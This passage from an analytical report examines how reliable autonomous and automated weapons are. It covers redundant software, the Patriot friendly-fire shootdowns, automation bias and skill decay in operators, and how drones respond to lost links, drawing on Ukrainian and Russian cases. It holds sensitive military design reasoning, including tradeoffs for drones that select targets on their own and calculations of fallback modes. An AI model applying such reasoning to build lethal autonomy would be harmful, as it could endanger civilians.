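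The experiment has limits. The programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The researchers also counted a version as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, even if the final launch decision was right, so the counts don't measure how often a real system would have launched a missile wrongly. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements. Knight and Leveson claimed only that nobody should calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates, not that extra versions are useless.

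The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models write code cheaply. Cost used to be the main obstacle, but cheap versions may not be diverse. If a single language model writes all of them, they could easily share more mistakes than the students' programs did. Two target-recognition networks trained on the same pictures could have the same problem.

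### A backup simple enough to be perfect

Two complicated programs can fail together for reasons that are hard to predict. A very simple backup avoids some of this difficulty because engineers may be able to argue that it has no relevant faults.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much reliability such a backup adds. Littlewood had encountered the problem in the early 1990s while helping to assess the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system used about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The second system was hard-wired and used no software, and either system could shut down the reactor.

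Call the complicated system A and the simple one B. The calculation uses two different kinds of probability:

- pA is the chance that A fails when the plant needs it.
- pB is the chance that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one situation in which it would fail.

Littlewood and Rushby then make a deliberately pessimistic assumption. If B has any fault, they assume that it fails every time A does. The plant is therefore in danger only if A fails on this occasion and B is imperfect. B's perfection is a fixed property of its design, so it is the same on easy days and hard ones, and A's failure today makes it no more or less likely. That is why multiplying is legitimate here:

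chance that the whole system fails ≤ pA × pB

The chance that two ordinary programs both fail is the product of their failure rates plus their covariance, which measures how much the same situations tend to make both fail. In the gun example with smoke, the product is 1 percent and the covariance adds 3 percentage points. Engineers rarely know the covariance, but the formula for a possibly perfect backup doesn't include it.

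The result holds only if each system can reach a safe state without the other, the two share as little equipment as possible, and B is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable. "Perfect" here means only that B has no dangerous failures, so a fault in its warning lamp wouldn't count. But a single dangerous failure in testing disproves the claim, and the engineers must then replace B altogether.

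People also have to estimate pA and pB, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood the requirements, the designers of B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate number, C, the chance that something defeats both systems:

chance that the whole system fails ≤ C + pA × pB

They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible, cautious value for C. British nuclear guidance recommends the same limit for claims about common causes. Sizewell's main system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. If assessors saw a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) that the hard-wired system was imperfect, multiplying the two would give one in 100,000, and adding C would give two in 100,000. Improving either system could then at most halve the risk, because C would remain. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues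 later extended the approach to backups that are only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

On an autonomous weapon, the best candidate for a possibly perfect backup is the area check, which blocks attacks outside a permitted zone. If a drone's learned function chooses a target outside the zone on one mission in 1,000, and the check has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault, the product of the two probabilities is again one in 100,000. But the drone may use satellite signals both to find targets and to check the boundary. If an enemy feeds it a false position on one mission in 1,000, targeting and the check fail together on those missions, so C alone is one in 1,000 even if the boundary program is flawless.

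A simple identification rule, however short, will certainly pick some wrong targets, so pB, the probability that it is imperfect, is 1. The formula also covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that needless shutdowns may become more common when either of two systems can shut down a reactor. A needless shutdown wastes electricity, but if either of two programs could order a ship's gun to fire, a needless shot might destroy a friendly aircraft.

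### The sums in a mine treaty

International law already applies this arithmetic to one simple kind of weapon, anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Under the 1996 Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, at most 10 percent of these mines may fail to self-destruct. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, and with both mechanisms together, at most one mine in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

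Out of 10,000 mines, then, 1,000 may fail to blow themselves up, but only ten may still be working after 120 days. The backup has to deactivate the other 990:

0.10 × b ≤ 0.001, so b ≤ 0.01

Here b is the backup's failure rate among mines that have failed to self-destruct. If 10 percent of mines fail to self-destruct, the most allowed, b can be at most 1 percent. If only 2 percent do, b can be as high as 5 percent.

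A backup that fails in 1 percent of all mines meets the limit only if the two mechanisms fail independently. If one timer controls both and sticks in one mine out of 500, then 20 of the 10,000 mines stay live for that reason alone, twice the limit of 10.

Batteries can make a backup more likely to work when the main mechanism fails, which is better than independence and the opposite of what smoke did to the two cameras. A mine that needs a battery to explode deactivates itself when the battery runs out. If the battery dies early, the self-destruct mechanism may fail, but the mine can't go off under someone's foot either. The designers of an attack drone can copy this by using a fuse that stays armed only while it has power, so that an electrical failure disarms it, though someone still has to clear up the explosive. Such a fuse doesn't help with a confident misidentification, because the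 power supply is still working.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that had two triggers for its warhead. A new and complicated magnetic sensor was supposed to explode it underneath a ship, where the hull was weakest. A simple contact trigger was supposed to serve as a backup, setting off the warhead if the torpedo hit the side of the ship instead. Both triggers were defective, and the Navy took almost two years of war to find out.

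The Navy had hardly tested either. According to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, it test-fired the exploder live only twice before the war, both times in 1926. One torpedo sank the target and the other passed beneath it without exploding. Torpedoes were expensive, and Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, writes that the Navy never fired a production model at a real target before the war. It used practice torpedoes with a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and counted a test as a success when the torpedo passed under the target ship as intended.

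The first fault discovered was in the depth control. In June 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia, had torpedoes fired through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they ran about 11 feet too deep. Submarines had already fired more than 800 of the torpedoes in combat. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, had blamed the crews and did not accept the finding until August.

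With the depth corrected, many torpedoes exploded before reaching the target. On 9 April 1943 the submarine Tunney fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, but they went off early and only lightly damaged one ship. On 24 June Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic trigger and rely on the backup.

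*Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) reports that the number of failures then seemed to rise. In July the submarine Tinosa fired one torpedo after another at a large, motionless tanker, and they struck it without exploding. Accounts give either eight or twelve duds. Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had torpedoes fired at underwater cliffs until one failed to explode, and a diver recovered it.

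The cause was the firing pin. According to the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners, a square hit stopped the torpedo so violently that the pin jammed against its guide rails and reached the primer too slowly to set it off. To confirm this, the Navy fitted exploders to ten dummy warheads and dropped them 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven failed. A glancing hit put less force on the pin, so the textbook shot, at right angles to the hull, was the most likely to fail. Crews had to aim for worse angles until workshops had made a stronger mechanism. Frank Blazich, a museum historian, describes a surviving fired exploder from the period with visibly bent guide rods.

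The faults had masked one another. A torpedo that ran too deep passed under the ship without touching it, and one that exploded early never reached it. The contact trigger didn't have to work in either case, so its fault went unnoticed until the Navy had dealt with the other two. The same can happen with any backup that operates only after something else has failed. Such a backup goes untested whenever the main mode succeeds, or fails in a way that ends the engagement before the backup can act.

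The Submarine Review is less critical of the Bureau of Ordnance than most accounts, and notes that the Bureau later developed much better exploders. But it still calls the first two years of the war the torpedo's real test period.

### Counting tests

One success in two firings gives almost no information. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 99 percent. Ten drops onto a steel plate, seven of which failed, were far more useful. The true failure rate could still have been anywhere from 35 to 93 percent, but even 35 percent would have been a disaster for a trigger that crews relied on.

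Showing that a backup is reliable takes many more tests than showing that it is unreliable. If a backup fails each test with probability b, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − b)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that b is below a given limit, testers need enough passes in a row that a backup with b at that limit would have less than a 5 percent chance of achieving them.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a single failure |
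|---|---|
| 20% (the gun's backup) | 14 |
| 1% (the mine's backup) | 299 |
| 0.1% (the mine as a whole) | 2,995 |

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can confirm the extremely low failure rates people expect of airliners, or confirm that separately written programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

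The gun needs only 14 tests, but each has to be a case in which the main mode has failed. Since it fails in one engagement in 20, waiting for 14 such cases would take about 280 engagements. The engineers could save time by switching the main mode off and testing the backup alone, but they would have to do this in smoke, or in whatever other conditions defeat the main mode, because a backup that hits on a clear day may miss in those conditions. Until they have done so, the 20 percent in the calculation is a guess.

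## Can people take over when the automation fails?

A human crew, unlike a backup program, can recognise situations that nobody planned for. But people are slow, and a missile may arrive before they understand what went wrong.

### How much time there is

A person who takes over from a failed weapon has to notice the fault, work out what is happening, decide and act. A missile flying at 300 m/s that a radar detects 15 km away arrives in 50 seconds. One flying at 900 m/s that a radar detects 25 km away arrives in about 28 seconds.

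Suppose the monitor needs 5 seconds to detect the fault, the operator needs 15 to understand the situation and 5 to decide, and the interceptor needs 10 to reach the missile. These invented figures add up to 35 seconds. The crew can stop the slower missile with 15 seconds to spare but cannot stop the faster one. Even the slower missile gets through if the automation works for the first 20 seconds and then fails, because only 30 seconds remain.

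Large numbers of targets also use up time. If one operator spends 10 seconds looking at each of 20 attack drones, the review takes 200 seconds, and drones flying at 30 m/s cover 6 km in that time. If the defenders detect them at 3 km, the operator can review only ten before the rest arrive. Two operators could review all 20 just in time if they never looked at the same drone, but that would leave no time for shooting.

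People cannot identify and aim at fast missiles manually, and they can do so against large groups of drones only if there are many operators. Manual control remains possible when the target is slow or the attack can wait. Lorries driving at 10 m/s take five minutes to cover 3 km of road, so a drone hunting them can circle while an operator examines its pictures, unless jamming has cut the link. A commander can also postpone a strike on a bridge until the next day.

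What the weapon does before people intervene also matters. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, distinguishes weapons that stop and wait for approval from supervised weapons, which carry on until someone intervenes. He treats the time between a failure and its correction as a key element of the risk. If a supervised gun starts misidentifying targets and attacks a new one every five seconds, it will have attacked four by the time an operator stops it 20 seconds later. A gun that needs approval will have attacked none, unless the operator accepted a misidentification and approved the attack.

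### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. In 2003 it twice shot down friendly aircraft, although its human crew could intervene.

Patriot's computers classify whatever the radar detects and display the results to operators as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

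*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. He considers that much automation reasonable for Safeguard, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are many more objects it could confuse. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

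In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missile engagements were too fast and complicated for people to control step by step. The Army was very confident in the system after the war. It then staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no general role against aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

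On the night of 22 to 23 March, an American Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the Tornado's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, had failed. The Register (2004) reports the British defence ministry's finding that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions, and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft. The ministry's accident summary adds that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

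Commanders then wanted a second look before anything launched. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so the system couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley thinks it searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker and found the plane instead.

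The standby arrangement was meant to put a person back in charge of firing, but it only gave people control of one switch. What the switch did depended on a mode that the officer either didn't know about or forgot under pressure. The crew of the destroyer John S. McCain had a similar problem when they lost track of which station controlled the steering.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the board knew the outcome, while Hawley doubts the crew even knew they were shooting at an aircraft. In his view, both crews did what the Army had taught them to do.

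### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board blamed a chain of failures. The identification signals between Patriot and friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as they had in many exercises. Data links between air defence systems were weak, so a battery could be "very much alone". The automatic protocol, suited to heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for skies full of friendly aircraft.

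Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot faced nine hostile ballistic missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a threat, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. A crew that trusts every alarm will do badly under those conditions, even if the software classifies almost everything correctly.

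The Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, destroying eight and probably the ninth. But two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising such a system. He would still keep the automatic mode, because people could not keep up with a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

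Immediately after the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft, but getting authorisation would often have taken too long against a ballistic missile. Patriot didn't fire again in that campaign, and luckily no more missiles came. The Air Force still held this authority when Hawley wrote in 2017.

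The U.S. Army also changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. According to Hawley, it added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it didn't lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes continued in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

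*Machine Failing* (2024), a scholarly article on military accidents, instead emphasizes flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. It uses the Patriot shootdowns and the McCain collision as evidence that these flaws contribute to accidents. Hawley partly agrees. He complains that the Pentagon usually tests how people work with a system when the system is nearly finished and it's too late for a redesign.

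### The ironies of automation

According to a 2003 Army briefing, the officers who controlled Patriot's fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a job partly because they think people do it unreliably, but they leave people to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Because the operators spend most of their time watching the machine work, they lose the practice they would need to take over.

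She added that an operator who takes over needs to be better than average, because something unusual has just gone wrong. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. In manually run plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, while the Patriot crew had a minute.

The first people to supervise a new automatic system have usually done the job by hand and can rely on that experience. Their successors never get it, which is why the US Navy had to rebuild its teaching of celestial navigation. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators almost never have to do the job themselves.

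Research on skill loss supports the first part of her argument. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles about people who had stopped using a skill they had learned. They had lost practically nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice, their average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person would by then do worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training.

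In the meta-analysis, people lost more skill at mental tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than at physical tasks and tasks that demand speed. A gunner who hasn't touched a hand crank for a year will therefore probably turn it well enough, but an operator who hasn't identified aircraft unaided for a year is a greater concern. The meta-analysis may overstate the loss for Bainbridge's operators, though, because they keep some contact with the job by watching a machine do it every day.

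*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) found the same split between manual and mental skills in airline pilots who were still working. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their handling of the controls was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

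Doctors who use software to help them find growths in the bowel may become worse at finding them without it within months. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

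The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same months. It also can't distinguish lost skill from lost attention, since a doctor who is used to seeing growths marked on the screen may look less carefully when nothing is marked. Of these studies, it comes closest to the case of a person backing up a learned recognition function, but it is a single study of 19 doctors, and searching a bowel differs from searching the sky for drones.

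### Trusting the machine too much

Even a skilled operator can fail as a backup by trusting the automation when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports despite contradictory evidence, and to miss problems the system hasn't flagged.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested trust in automated advice with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, with help from an AI system or a human analyst in some versions of the task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Trust also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

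The respondents were members of the public answering a survey, and their wrong answers put no lives at risk. A trained crew might be more careful, or it might have learned in training to trust the system, as the Patriot crews did. Still, the result suggests that a short introduction to a new AI tool could leave operators more gullible than no introduction.

The US military had a close call of this sort during the war with Iran in spring 2026. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a circulated report which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at Special Operations Command had given information about the ship's manifest to a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered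 US-China war* adds that the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report.

Officials caught the error only when they looked at the intelligence again, with aircraft already in the air and armed personnel preparing to board the ship. The analyst and the officials who started the operation to intercept it had all missed the mistake. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, recipients had treated the document as regular intelligence. AI had helped put it into the standard format, so they had less reason to suspect that it contained a chatbot's guess.

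The account comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is not public how the officials discovered the error, and TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says the same about which checks the report had already passed. The late catch may have been due to procedure or luck. The officials had time for a second look because sending people to board a ship is slow. A Patriot crew with the same false information and one minute to act would have had much less chance of finding the mistake.

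Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that some of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. This is only their impression, but it fits Bainbridge's worry about the second generation.

People sometimes rightly overrule a machine. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided not to alert his superiors when a computerised warning system falsely reported an American missile launch. But people can also agree on the wrong answer without any AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the targets were the enemy. He authorised them to shoot, and they wounded two American soldiers.

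Ramos thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he wouldn't let it make the decision in close combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the sky or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing. The Patriot shootdowns are a reason to be careful with that distinction, because the sky over Iraq was crowded with friendly aircraft.

### Drills, crews, displays and limits

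Supporters of manual backups can address much of this criticism by changing how people work with the automation. Most of the evidence comes from simulators.

One way to keep people ready to take over is to switch the automation off regularly. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had volunteers perform a simulated flying task while automation monitored the engines. In the first 40 minutes, the volunteers detected few of the automation's failures. Some of them then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than those who had never taken over. This suggests that brief manual work makes people better monitors, but it doesn't show that ten minutes would restore a skill someone lost years ago.

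A missile battery could do something similar by running in semi-automatic mode during quiet periods and having the crew classify friendly traffic themselves. Hawley also criticises the Army for rote drills and wants crews to face "tough cases" that stretch their understanding of the system. Simulators help only up to a point, because the extreme situations where people most need to intervene are also the hardest to train for.

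Adding people to the crew is less obviously useful. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to follow a wrong automated instruction, and just as likely to miss an event that the automation hadn't reported. Training that explained automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of unreported events they missed. A second operator can share the work of reviewing 20 drones, but is probably a better check on the machine with a separate source of information than with another view of the same screen.

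Displays can help by showing the software's current confidence. McGuirl and Sarter tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), with 30 flying instructors and a neural network that advised them about ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 simulated approaches. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the rest saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more willing to reverse a response that wasn't working.

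Displaying the network's confidence would not help when the network is confidently wrong, because a high figure would only make the operator surer too. In those cases the operator also needs on-screen evidence that didn't pass through the network, such as the raw picture or a flight plan, and enough time to look at it.

The last remedy is to limit how much one person supervises. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. Each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16.

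That doesn't make 12 a safe number for other weapons, because the participants were redirecting missiles, not taking over target identification from a failed network. A force can get a first estimate of its own limit by dividing the time available by the time each decision takes. For the drones detected at 3 km, that gives at most ten per operator, so a force that assigns 20 to one person has a manual backup for at most half of them.

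## What should a weapon do when its radio link or satellite signal is jammed?

Even an operator with only one drone to watch and plenty of time to think can't act as a backup if the enemy has jammed the radio. Jamming means transmitting noise that drowns out a signal. It can cut the link that carries a drone's video to its operator and the operator's commands back to the drone. It can also block the satellite signals that a drone, bomb or shell uses to find its position. A weapon may lose either or both, so its designers have to decide in advance what it will do.

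### When software is the backup

Attack drones in Ukraine usually use the learned function as the fallback, whereas so far it has mostly been the main mode, backed up by a person or something simpler. A pilot flies the drone by watching its video, and software takes over if the signal fails. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, Russia and Ukraine have been developing machine vision for drones since at least mid-2023. The software stores an image of the target and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the target moves. Ukraine wanted this because drones were losing their signal before they reached their targets.

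Jamming is also often heaviest near fixed targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026), and that is where the pilot most needs the video feed.

Another reason to rely on software is that drone pilots get killed. Kramer (2026) describes them as prime targets in the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week.

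This arrangement reverses the Simplex architecture by making the part that people understand least the backup. Monitoring is easier, because a missing signal is much easier to detect than a wrong label. But the learned function runs only when the radio link is down, so a human backup that depends on that link is never available to correct it.

Jamming also lets the enemy influence when the software takes over. If a drone chooses its own targets when it loses its link, a jammer set up to protect a town will cause the drones above that town to select targets without a human operator.

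### Choosing a response to a lost link

Short gaps in the signal are normal, and a drone can hold its heading and height until the next command arrives. If the gap lasts, designers have several options.

| Response | Value to the mission | Risk to civilians | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Attack fails, but the drone can fly again | Low, if it can find its way | Low |
| Loiter and wait for the link | Attack may still succeed | Low until the battery runs out | Grows with time |
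| Land | Attack fails | A live warhead may lie on the ground | High |
| Disarm and come down | Attack fails | Low, apart from falling wreckage and leftover explosive | High |
| Self-destruct | Attack fails and the drone is gone | Depends on what is underneath | Low |
| Continue to the assigned target | High if the target stays put | Depends on how long ago a person last looked | Low if the warhead works |
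| Select a new target | High where enemy targets are plentiful | Highest | Low if the warhead works |

A drone can return only if it knows where it is. The Ukrainian defence ministry told RBC-Ukraine that the enemy often jams or falsifies satellite navigation more than 50 km beyond the front line, so the jamming that triggers a return can also prevent it. Battery life is another limit. A drone with 20 minutes of power can return only if it loses the link in the first ten. If it loses the link after eight minutes, it has 12 left and needs eight to get home, so it can circle for at most four before heading back.

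A jammed drone that lands and disarms itself spares people nearby, but whoever finds it can study it. Some of the Russian AI-guided drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia in 2026 failed to explode. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, their computers had no encryption, so Ukrainian investigators could read the stored maps and the list of objects the drones were trained to attack. Self-destruction prevents this, but the drone then explodes in a place nobody chose. If the computer encrypted its memory, or erased it when the link failed, a captor would learn less, and the force that launched the drone would have less reason to blow it up over a street.

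If the weapon continues its attack, the main question is how old the human decision will be when it hits. Suppose a drone flying at 30 m/s loses its link 300 metres from a vehicle that its pilot has selected. It arrives ten seconds later, and someone on foot could have walked about 14 metres in that time. If it loses the link 6 km away, it takes 200 seconds to arrive, and the same person could have walked 280 metres, enough to get from well outside the blast to right beside the vehicle. A parked bomber or a bridge will still be there after 200 seconds, but the people around it may have changed since the pilot last saw it.

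Designers can combine these responses. For example, a drone could finish an attack that its pilot had confirmed within the last 15 seconds. Otherwise, it could circle until its battery ran low, then disarm and land in a field that planners had picked before the flight. A drone that selects new targets while jammed has no such limit, and nobody can call it off, so it is hard to reconcile with the draft treaty wording on deactivation (see "What do military rules and treaty texts require?").

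### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) attacked Russian bombers at four air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia on trucks. *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the SSU launched 117 drones and struck more than 40 aircraft. Pilots outside Russia controlled the drones through Russian mobile phone networks.

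The Security Service of Ukraine claimed in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal", and that their warheads went off automatically on contact with a specific target.

This claim is more modest than it sounds, because following a planned route doesn't require AI. The drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that flies between set points and has built-in failure routines, and a simple switch can set off a warhead on contact. Janes, a defence publisher, thinks operators probably took manual control near the targets. CSIS thinks it likely that recognition software helped the pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, but notes that nobody has publicly confirmed an autonomous strike. The SSU's statement doesn't give figures for how many drones lost their signal or how many of those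 hit an aircraft, so nobody can calculate the fallback's success rate.

Even if the whole claim is true, these drones flew on to targets that people had chosen beforehand, on military airfields where few civilians were likely to be.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces tested drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The article treats the story as unconfirmed.

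The report is based on the account of Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), supplied the technology. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* quotes him as saying that the drones flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they found and attacked targets themselves. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. He told New Scientist about the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy in London.

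The drones sent back no video, so nobody watched the attacks, and Ukrainian pilots sent other drones to look at the area afterwards. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports the conclusion that the ten drones had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". A pilot who finds a wrecked truck can't tell what the software classified it as, and another weapon may have hit it, since the front was heavily contested. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in making the technology sound effective, though he volunteered that Ukraine never used it more widely, which he would have little reason to invent if he were promoting it.

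Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* describes the drones as "cut off from their communications link", as if they had lost it. Kokhanovskyy's description suggests they were meant to work without one. If so, autonomy was their main mode, they had no fallback, and we can learn little from the test about how a piloted drone should respond to jamming.

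### A drone without an antenna

The evidence is better for the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, Kramer reports that operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to pick its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank.

Investigators found no antenna on the drone for communicating with an operator. Its absence proves only that nobody was steering by radio, because a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need one either. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) also lists a camera, a small Nvidia computer, stored images of the terrain, and code that showed which objects the drone had learned to attack. About six drones flew together without transmitting anything.

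The evidence is not conclusive. Nvidia confirmed that the Times's photographs showed one of its computers, but Meduza points out that the photographs were of two other drones, and the Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people. The account of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS analysis of Spider's Web, considers this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system causing civilian deaths.

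On its way to the petrol station, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. Bad navigation and a live warhead seem to have caused the deaths, rather than software that mistook a person for a tank. A rule restricting the drone to targets chosen by humans would not have saved anyone, because people had chosen the civilian petrol station as its destination. Keeping the warhead unarmed until the final dive might have saved lives.

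### Steering through a cable

A pilot can keep control of a drone despite radio jamming by steering it through a fibre-optic cable, which Kramer mentions as one of the usual ways to fly drones in this war. The drone unwinds the cable from an onboard spool as it flies. Video and commands travel through the cable as light, which radio noise doesn't affect. Armies have steered anti-tank missiles through wires in much the same way since the Cold War. The drone doesn't need any learned function, and the pilot can watch the target until the last moment and call off the attack.

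The drone has to lift the cable, however, and can't fly farther than the cable reaches. Suppose a drone can carry 3 kg, and the fibre and spool weigh 100 grams per kilometre (both invented figures). A 10 km cable leaves 2 kg for the warhead, and a 30 km cable leaves nothing. On those figures, a cable couldn't replace the autonomous navigation that Ukraine uses for strikes up to 200 km behind the front. The pilot must also stay within a cable's length of the target, so the cable does little to protect pilots. And because a cable can snag or break, the drone still needs a lost-link response.

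### Excalibur and the loss of satellite guidance

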